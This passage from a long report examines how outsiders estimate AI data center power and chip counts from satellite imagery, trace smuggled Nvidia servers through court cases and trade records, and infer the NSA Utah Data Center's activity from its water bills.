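Epoch AI extrapolated the start date for Buildings 7 and 8 from Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had started operating seven months later, in April, and added seven months to March. But the same entry gives 23 May as Building 3's start date. Using that date would move Building 8's estimated start from the beginning of November to the middle of the month.

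The delay in the whole project is larger than this discrepancy. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected Abilene to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. It estimates 147 MW for each building, so passing 1 gigawatt takes seven buildings, and Oracle had delivered only six by 10 September. The site probably reached 1 gigawatt about four months late.

### From fans to megawatts at Google's Omaha site

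To convert equipment into power, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their dimensions and the heat they can remove. It uses separate models for different equipment. The estimate for an air-cooled chiller depends on the number of fans. For other types, the diameter of the fans or the floor area of the unit may also matter. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

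IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off inside the building, so total cooling capacity is a little more than IT power. It is less than facility power because some of the electricity runs equipment outside. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the operator. Air cooling tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling because it is less efficient.

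The first part of the calculation can work well, as it does for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for these 14 fans, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document for the site gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit figure then converts as follows:

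144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by only 0.6%, a close match for a method that starts with a photograph. But the permit gives a flow of water, and converting that to heat relies on the industry convention that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) as it passes through the tower. If Google's engineers designed for a drop of 15 °F, the same flow would carry away 50% more heat, or about 318 MW in total. The match confirms that Epoch AI measured the size of the towers correctly, but it depends on Google running them in a standard way.

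Cooling capacity can also differ greatly from IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead has to lie between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling would suggest an IT power of 175 to 210 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare towers, which operators install in case of breakdowns, could explain part of the gap, as could a smaller temperature drop than the convention assumes. Someone who applied the formula to the seven towers without other evidence would have estimated more than twice the computing equipment that Epoch AI thinks the building has.

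The type of chip makes an even larger difference. Google does not say what is in each building, so Epoch AI infers the chips from its estimates of what the company owned at the time, usually assuming a delay of three months between sale and use. Each Omaha building has 79 MW, but the first, which opened in 2024, comes to 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, to 111,000. A fifth building planned for 2028 could look identical to the first from a satellite but would add about 400,000, ten times as much.

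### The choice of 147 MW for Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources for Abilene's power capacity, some of them direct reports and others results from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

The choice is close to the bottom of the range, but the number of chips supports it. Crusoe disclosed that each building would have 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. When analysts know the number of chips, they can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling equipment:

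IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14.

The factor of 1.14 covers network switches and other computing equipment outside the AI servers. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers have a rated power of about 1,200 watts, and each chip's share of the rest of the server brings this to about 1,830 watts. The formula then gives

50,000 × 1,830 W × 1.14 ≈ 104 MW.

Multiplying the IT power by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 146 MW, almost exactly the chosen figure. Epoch AI considers a calculation from chips more reliable than one from cooling equipment, though the required information is harder to get. The chip-based estimate also agrees with the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe reported.

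Although the photographs don't show the chips, the cooling equipment visible in them can help to interpret what a company says about its chips. A "GB200" is strictly a package of two processors, but people in the industry often use the name for one. If 50,000 had meant packages, each building would need about 290 MW, which is far above the highest of the six estimates and so rules out that reading.

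In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them, or 103 MW each. This supports the estimate but is not entirely independent evidence, because Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project and may have taken the number from the same design documents. Oracle's figure, like the estimate, is a capacity and does not measure how heavily OpenAI is using the machines.

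If each building draws 147 MW at full load, all eight would draw 1,176 MW. The six sources imply totals from about 1,110 to 1,520 MW. Epoch AI judged that an existing 200 MW substation was enough to power the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW. Either the gas turbines next to Building 2 supplied the difference, or the buildings were not drawing their full capacity.

Each processor of this generation performs about as well as 2.5 H100s, so each building has roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, in line with the 127,000 listed for Building 1, and the whole site has about a million. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives $31.2 billion for Abilene. The rate it used in November 2025, $44 billion per gigawatt, would put the estimate at about $36 billion. Such an estimate could reveal a very large misstatement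 of spending in a company's accounts, but not a difference of a few billion dollars.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of equipment in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. For a 103 MW building, the estimate would be between 79 and 122 MW.

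These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data, and a model fitted to known cases usually does worse on new ones. One result in five falls outside even Epoch AI's broader margin, a factor of 1.4. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, because the same machine removes more or less heat depending on the temperatures and fan speeds its operator chooses. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it has identified the equipment correctly.

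Misidentified equipment can produce much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook rows of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. A fan that blows air over dry coils removes much less heat than a fan of the same size in a tower that evaporates water, so the cooling tower model greatly overstated the capacity. Epoch AI noticed that something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but might have missed the mistake if the number had been plausible.

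Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external cooling equipment, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The cooling model does not cover these buildings, so analysts have to rely on permits, generators, substations or statements from the company. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as AI servers produce more heat in less space. In September 2026 Huawei launched an architecture that stacks the parts of a data center vertically, with the cooling layer at the bottom, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Debuts World's First 3D Data Center Architecture* (2026). Designs like this could also make electricity use harder to estimate, because the heat may not leave through equipment on the roof.

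Unlisted sites are another source of error. The database began with 13 American data centers, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by early December its estimated coverage had reached 46%. The database concentrates on the United States, mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and gives priority to the largest. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a substantial amount of computing. An organization's medium-sized data center could therefore be missing from the database even if the organization never tried to hide it.

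### Moving fans

Thermal satellite images can help show whether a finished building is running, and ordinary optical images sometimes contain a clue too. Many satellite cameras record the red, green and blue parts of a picture a fraction of a second apart. Stationary objects line up across the three parts, but the blades of a turning fan move between exposures and leave coloured smudges.

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* uses these smudges to date the opening of two buildings at a Meta data center in Utah. The smudges appear on many of the cooling fans in one image, and there are cars at the building entrances. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence that both buildings are operational and puts the site at 133 MW of IT power and 151,000 H100-equivalents.

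The fans are better evidence than the cars, which could belong to electricians finishing the installation. Turning fans show that the cooling system is on, and operators have little reason to run many of them for long without heat to remove. But operators do run the fans during tests, before any customer's work begins. The image also does not reliably show how fast the fans are turning, so it cannot distinguish a half-used building from a fully used one.

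Stopped fans are much weaker evidence than moving ones, because an operator can switch some off in cold weather or when there is less work. A company would need to explain moving fans on a building it describes as empty, but it could have a good reason for stopped fans on a building it says is in use.

Without an image of moving fans, an estimate of when a building opened may depend on little more than elapsed time. At Omaha, Epoch AI considered the first building operational because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five months. It dated the third building's opening to 30 June 2026 because only minor work remained in mid-May. These are reasonable guesses, but either could be wrong by several months.

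### Huawei's Horinger site, where permits are scarce

Estimates for China have to rely more on images than estimates for American sites, where permits and company disclosures supply much of the evidence. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. It notes that the largest tenant does not file the annual report required of companies listed in the United States, that several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and that most original sources are in Chinese. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts.

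Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing capacity mainly from commercial satellite images. Crews began clearing land for its three zones in October 2023. The three-storey buildings are nearly identical, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. The cooling equipment in the images had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that more towers were still to be installed.

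The method can also help identify AI data centers. Satellite images usually can't show whether a data center is for AI, but here the difference in cooling between otherwise similar buildings is a good indication. Huawei's documents support this, since they describe servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models.

Four buildings remained, with an estimated total of 286 MW of IT power. Three had shown signs of operation. An image from March 2026 shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above some of the first building's cooling towers, and later images show coloured smudges on fans at the other two. The fourth had shown no such sign, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases that building's opening date on a local government notice that Huawei had filed for acceptance of the completed building around 23 September. Allowing three months to install the servers puts the opening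 in late December. The notice provided some of the information that a building permit or state filing provides in Texas.

The directory entry gives much lower figures for capacity in use, 170 MW for the three working buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The second figure is below 286 MW because it reflects the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, about 76%. No image can confirm this percentage, and it may not apply to Huawei's buildings. If their racks were full, the site would have about a third more computing capacity in use.

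Cottier and Bye again inferred the chips from sales, this time assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used 11% of estimated 910C sales, which is plausible for one of the country's largest sites.

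The interval is wide but narrow enough for Cottier and Bye's comparison. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth as many. The ranking within China is much less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100-equivalents for another site in Inner Mongolia, which is within Horinger's interval. Epoch AI based that estimate on images and chip data, without permits or company disclosures, and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

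### Doubts about measuring computing power from orbit

In late 2024, before Epoch AI launched its database, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They wrote that it was difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or the power they consumed. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that optical images cannot show processors or other indoor equipment, but says the images can still independently confirm visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

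Both positions have held up fairly well in the cases since then. If Heim and Pilz's doubts about power extend to capacity, they were too pessimistic, because Epoch AI can usually estimate capacity to within a factor of 1.4. They are still right about consumption, because a building has the same cooling towers and chillers whether its servers are 60% or 80% busy. An outsider could use the method to challenge a company that claimed a gigawatt of capacity and had cooling for only a tenth of it, but not one that exaggerated how much of its capacity it was using.

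Their doubts about chips were also justified. The processor count for Abilene came from Crusoe, and Epoch AI inferred the chip types at Omaha and Horinger from sales estimates. Analysts can use the images to estimate the maximum number of chips a building could power and cool, but to learn which chips are inside, they need information from someone who sold, shipped or installed them.

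## Nvidia servers in transit: what chip shipments leave behind

AI chips come from a few very large factories and travel to data centers as small, expensive, but otherwise ordinary freight. Satellites can photograph the buildings at both ends. The evidence of the journey between them is mostly invoices, customs entries, serial numbers and inspections.

### From the chip factory to the server

Nvidia designs its processors but does not manufacture them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one module. Manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro then build the modules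 into servers.

Chip factories are easy to find because their owners announce them, the largest cover tens of hectares, and construction takes years. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. But the same factory can make phone processors as well as AI chips, and its roof looks the same either way.

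| Stage | What images can show | What only records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Location, expansion, power and cooling equipment | Number and type of chips, customer |
| Memory and packaging plants | Location and expansion | Number of modules, customer |
| Server assembly | Buildings, lorries at the loading docks | Which servers contain AI chips, serial numbers, buyer |
| Freight | Lorries, ships and aircraft | Contents, value, declared destination |
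| Data center | Buildings, cooling equipment, signs of operation | Type of chip, owner, user |

The silicon itself takes up very little space. Suppose an organization orders 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, enough for two of the buildings at Abilene. Each processor contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres. A wafer, the 300-millimetre disc on which factories make chips, has room for about 60 such pieces, so the order needs

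100,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,300 wafers.

The wafers weigh about 128 grams each, or roughly 425 kilograms in total. Defective chips would raise the number of wafers needed somewhat, but a factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month would still need only a day or two to process the whole order.

### A hundred lorries

The finished servers are much heavier than the silicon, because they include metal frames, cables, power supplies and cooling plates. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 processors and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. For 100,000 processors, the freight comes to

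100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390 racks

1,390 × 1.36 tonnes ≈ 1,890 tonnes

1,890 ÷ 20 tonnes per lorry ≈ 95 lorry loads.

In practice the order would need closer to 100 lorries, since only 14 whole racks fit within 20 tonnes. Moving the racks by air would take about 19 flights at 100 tonnes each. Crates add weight, and newer racks may be heavier. At 2 tonnes a rack, the order would fill 139 lorries.

A hundred lorries over ten weeks is two per working day, far fewer than a building site receives. One hectare of concrete floor 20 centimetres thick weighs about 4,800 tonnes, two and a half times as much as all the racks. A sharp optical image can show a lorry at a loading dock, but not whether it holds servers or office furniture. A satellite that passes once a day would also miss most deliveries.

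The racks are far more valuable than ordinary freight. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, estimates that $2.5 billion of servers in one criminal case contained about 80,000 chips, which works out to roughly $31,000 per chip. At that price, a lorry with 14 racks carries about $31 million of equipment. Sellers, banks, insurers and customs officers have reason to keep records of such a load.

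### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men for allegedly conspiring to break these rules. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the Californian server manufacturer Super Micro and was then on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker who worked with them.

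According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" by prosecutors, posed as the final user of the servers. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro shipped servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through Taiwan to Company-1, which sent them on to China without a licence. Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totalled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but the department gives the value of those servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million. Epoch AI assumes in its model that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China in total.

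Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea confirms his own part in a scheme but does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and his trial is due in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

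Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its chief executive describes the company as a victim. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company published few details of the findings and that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed it in June. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, in August over exports of AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

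The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what started the investigation. The evidence it describes came from people and records close to the servers, including encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them, documents naming Company-1 as the user, and surveillance camera footage from a warehouse. Super Micro's compliance staff had also become suspicious, and they held back shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

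Prosecutors say that the defendants deceived auditors with thousands of non-working replica servers, some of which reappeared when the US Commerce Department inspected a warehouse in December 2025. An inspector cannot tell whether servers are real by counting them and reading their labels, and has to switch them on.

Remote sensing could have helped with a different question, whether Company-1 had anywhere to run the servers. Prosecutors allege that it lacked the capacity to store or use them. If half of the estimated 80,000 chips were B200s rated at 1,000 watts and the rest older models rated at 700 watts, the IT power needed to run them all would be

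80,000 × 850 W × 1.74 ≈ 118 MW,

more than one of the buildings at Abilene. An analyst could have looked for a data center of that size at the addresses Company-1 gave. Finding none would not have proved diversion, because Company-1 could have rented space in several buildings owned by others. The indictment includes an allegation that false leases were prepared to suggest exactly that, so an investigator would have needed to ask the landlords.

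### Customs entries and tax invoices

A gap between reported imports and installed equipment raised similar questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 processors at the company's sites.

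The 50,000 missing processors could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that weren't counted. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold, but Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The Justice Department later alleged, in an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

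Investigators without a supplier's records can search trade data, but they find only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $31,000 each, that is roughly 430 chips, about a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025.

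The gap is partly due to how customs records work. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and the international customs heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. The United States also releases manifests for sea cargo but not air cargo, and importers can ask it to keep their names confidential.

Records at the destination can reveal more. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes dated July 2025 to January 2026. Invoices held by China's tax authority showed that the server company Sharetronic had obtained almost 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices did not show which chips the servers contained or where Sharetronic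 had bought them.

Epoch AI had to estimate the total indirectly. It added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed these were probably around a quarter of the real traffic. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and their typical sales. Combining the two gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 90% of the documented 282,000 comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, so that figure depends heavily on allegations that courts have not yet tested.

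### Serial numbers, trackers and chips that report their location

A serial number lets a manufacturer connect a server with an order, a buyer and a delivery address, but it is useful only if someone later reads it from the machine. Nvidia sometimes sends staff to check. One $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. Smaller orders attract less attention, and processors become harder to follow once a manufacturer has built them into servers.

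Governments can also check shipments in transit. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to make sure Nvidia servers reached their intended data centers (Taipei Times, 2025). Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use their servers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some high-risk shipments of AI servers. A tracker can show where a diverted shipment went, but only if investigators had already chosen to track it.

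A chip that reports its own location would not need to be singled out in advance. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the chip answers messages from servers at known places around the world, and the response time limits how far away it can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away, because the signal has to make a round trip. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, whose nearest territory is well over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much less informative, because congestion also causes delays. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shanghai or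 from one on a busy network in Malaysia.

The method depends on a secret digital key that identifies each chip. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against tampering. Physical inspections could start immediately, without new chips, but inspectors would have to enter the data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Location reports could be less intrusive, since they might reveal only a chip's general area.

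In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed making location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Nvidia has objected to building remote controls into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which suggests that it could also lose customers if reporting became mandatory. These objections are strongest against a mechanism that can disable a chip. A location check can be much more limited, but the owner must still let the chip communicate with outside servers, which operators of isolated, high-security data centers may refuse to do.

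### What a buyer reveals, and to whom

An organization that buys its own AI servers gives the seller its name, a delivery address and, for restricted chips, a statement of who will use them. Its bank records the payment, the carrier records the weight and route, and customs officials record the declared contents and value. These records would be the same if an AI system placed the order, because they identify the company and not whoever made the decision. If the organization rents its computing, the provider has the purchase records instead.

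Most of these record-holders keep the information confidential unless a government demands it. Even Nvidia may know only the first buyer, because it sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries. Purchases still reveal more about who owns the chips than about where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to a company when its database of sites accounted for only 15%. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

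The chips begin to leave a physical footprint when someone switches them on, and its size depends on how many are in one place. Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. At the 790 to 1,230 H100-equivalents per megawatt of New Carlisle and Abilene, these would together need about 540 to 840 MW of IT power, two to three times the estimate for Huawei's four buildings at Horinger. But one Chinese dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Three hundred H100s need less than 0.4 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect a data center.

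## The NSA's Utah Data Center: inferring activity from water records

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water that they buy from a local supplier. The supplier's bills are therefore evidence of a data center's activity, and the data center's owner does not control them. The best-known dispute over such bills concerns the Utah Data Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Like many future AI-run organizations, the NSA mainly produces information. Only American intelligence agencies use the site, so its bills don't include water used for commercial tenants.

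The center stands at Camp Williams, a National Guard post in Bluffdale, about 25 miles (40 km) south of Salt Lake City. The NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives its size as one million square feet, with 100 to 200 permanent employees. According to KCUR's *Booting Up* (2013), the computers are in four data halls covering 100,000 square feet, about a tenth of the space, and the rest of the complex includes generators, diesel tanks, substations, water tanks and chilling plants. Intelligence analysts log in from elsewhere. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed construction, planned for 30 MW of electricity in the first phase and possibly 35 MW more later, according to Data Center Knowledge. Press reports usually give the 65 MW total.

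The site relies heavily on evaporative cooling. In a typical system, chillers move heat from the data halls into water, some of which evaporates in cooling towers. Dissolved minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator regularly drains some of the remaining water (called blowdown) and adds fresh water to replace both losses. Bluffdale's bills cover all the water the city delivers, whether it later evaporates or drains away.

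### How the bills became public

Before the center opened, KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* reported that it could need up to 1.7 million gallons (6.4 million litres) a day. The Army Corps predicted 1 million gallons a day. Utah is the second-driest American state, and Bluffdale was selling the water to the NSA at a discount, so Salt Lake Tribune reporter Nate Carlisle set out to learn how much the agency was using.

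The documents Carlisle received in response to a May 2013 request had nearly all the water figures blacked out, according to Gizmodo's *Why the NSA Is Even Keeping Its Water Bill a Secret*. David Sherman, an associate director at the NSA, defended the secrecy in a letter, arguing that anyone who knew the rate of water use could work out the center's computing power, and from that how much intelligence the agency was collecting.

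Carlisle made another request in December. Bluffdale refused it, citing the NSA's opposition and a state law protecting the security of government property and programs (Salt Lake Tribune, 2014). Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee, which voted 5–0 in March 2014 to order the release. One member, Ernest Rowley, said the water belonged to the public. Another, Patricia Smith-Mansfield, did not think the figures would jeopardize the NSA, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records*.

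Bluffdale's council soon removed the state committee from its appeals process, so anyone whose records request the city refuses can now appeal only to the council and then to a court. The city attorney said the change had nothing to do with Carlisle's request (Associated Press' *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*). Reporters have still obtained figures from the city since then.

The first bills showed average use of 2 to 4 million gallons a month, according to FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center*. The Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* reports more than 128 million gallons for the year to May 2022, and Grist reports more than 126 million for the year to September 2025. The last column below shows how much heat the water would have removed if all of it had evaporated.

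| Period | Water use (gallons) | Daily average (gallons) | Heat removed if all evaporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast | – | 1,700,000 | 182 MW |
| April 2012 | 58,000 | 1,900 | 0.2 MW |
| July 2013 | 6.2 million | 200,000 | 21 MW |
| January 2014 | 4.9 million | 158,000 | 17 MW |
| February 2014 | 2.8 million | 100,000 | 11 MW |
| June 2021 to May 2022 | 128 million | 351,000 | 38 MW |
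| October 2024 to September 2025 | 126 million | 345,000 | 37 MW |

### From water to heat

A US gallon of water weighs 3.785 kilograms, and evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.45 megajoules (MJ). For the latest year, the calculation is

126 million gallons × 3.785 kg ≈ 477 million kg

477 million kg × 2.45 MJ/kg ≈ 1.17 billion MJ

1.17 billion MJ ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 37 MW.

This is not the site's total power, partly because some of the water never evaporates. The NSA told the Standard-Examiner that it had returned more than 34.5 million gallons in the year to May 2022, or 27% of its supply. In summer this water irrigates the park at Bluffdale's city hall and a nearby subdivision, and in winter it goes to the Jordan River. If the agency returned the same share in 2024–25, evaporation removed about 27 MW of heat.

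Outsiders cannot verify that 27% of the water is drained, but the proportion is normal. Engineers measure this by "cycles of concentration", which EPA's *WaterSense at Work Section 6.3 Cooling Towers* (2012) calculates as fresh water added divided by water drained. The NSA's figures give 128 ÷ 34.5, or about 3.7 cycles. Many systems run at two to four, according to the Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10*. At two cycles, half the water would drain away, and 126 million gallons would remove only about 19 MW of heat.

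The heat leaving the data halls is smaller still, because the towers also shed heat from the chillers' motors. A rule of thumb in EPA's *Water Efficiency Management Guide* (2017) is that a tower evaporates 1.8 gallons per ton-hour of cooling, or 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat removed from the building. By that rule, the 92 million gallons left after drainage would correspond to roughly 20 MW of heat from the building. The other 7 MW or so would come mostly from the chillers.

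The errors so far all make the true figure lower than 37 MW, but heat can also leave without evaporating water, which would make it higher. Mark Monroe, an engineer at the design firm DLB Associates, told Data Center Knowledge (2014) that the monthly swings in the NSA's water bills suggested a system that cools with outside air when the weather is cool enough. Utah's air is cool for most of the year and on many summer nights, so the servers could run at full power for long periods while the towers evaporated little or no water.

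Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, about ten miles away, shows how large this error can be. According to Meta figures quoted by Grist, in 2024 the site used more than 35 million gallons of water and 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 114 MW. If all that water had evaporated, it would have removed only about 10 MW of heat. An analyst who treated water as a measure of total power would have underestimated the site's electricity use by a factor of 11.

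The water bills suggest that the NSA site's average facility power in 2024–25 was at least roughly 27 MW, and they don't rule out an average as high as the 65 MW supply. The lower figure is approximate because in hot, dry weather some of the evaporation cools incoming air instead of removing heat from the building.

### Was the center running in 2014?

The first bills to come out were so far below the forecasts that some observers doubted the center was working. James Bamford, the author of several books about the NSA, told the Associated Press that it was probably not fully running. He thought the forecasts were unlikely to be wrong, because the government had plenty of experience with data centers. Electrical problems had also delayed the opening planned for October 2013, and the agency refused to say whether the center was operating.

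Monroe objected that engineers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the hottest day, with every server busy. Average use might be only 20% to 30% of that peak, even in a fully loaded data center.

The physics supports Monroe's doubts about the forecast. Removing 65 MW of heat by evaporation alone takes about 605,000 gallons of water a day, or about 830,000 if 27% of the supply drains away. The forecast of 1.7 million seems to have included a very generous margin, much more drainage, or room for a later expansion. Comparing the water bills with that forecast made the site look much more idle than it was.

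Bamford was probably still right that the center was not fully running. Two to four million gallons a month is 4% to 8% of the highest forecast, well below Monroe's range, and 8% to 16% of the more realistic peak of 830,000 gallons a day. By 2021–22, use had risen to 21% of the highest forecast, or 42% of the realistic peak. Either share is consistent with a fully loaded data center but doesn't prove that the NSA had one.

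High water use does not necessarily mean that a data center's servers are running. The facility used 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, the most of any month in the early bills and enough to have removed up to 21 MW of heat. But in September an NSA spokeswoman told reporters that the facility was ready to begin installing its machines. If that was accurate, very little of July's water can have cooled working servers. Pete Ashdown, the head of the local internet provider XMission, asked FOX 13 where the water was going, since an empty warehouse needs no cooling. Builders might have been filling tanks, testing the cooling system or watering the ground, but the bill gives only the volume used.

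### From heat to computing to intelligence

The NSA's argument requires three more steps after inferring heat from water use. The first, inferring electricity use from heat, is easy because the two are almost equal. That step also added little to what the public already knew, because the Army Corps had published the planned electricity supply.

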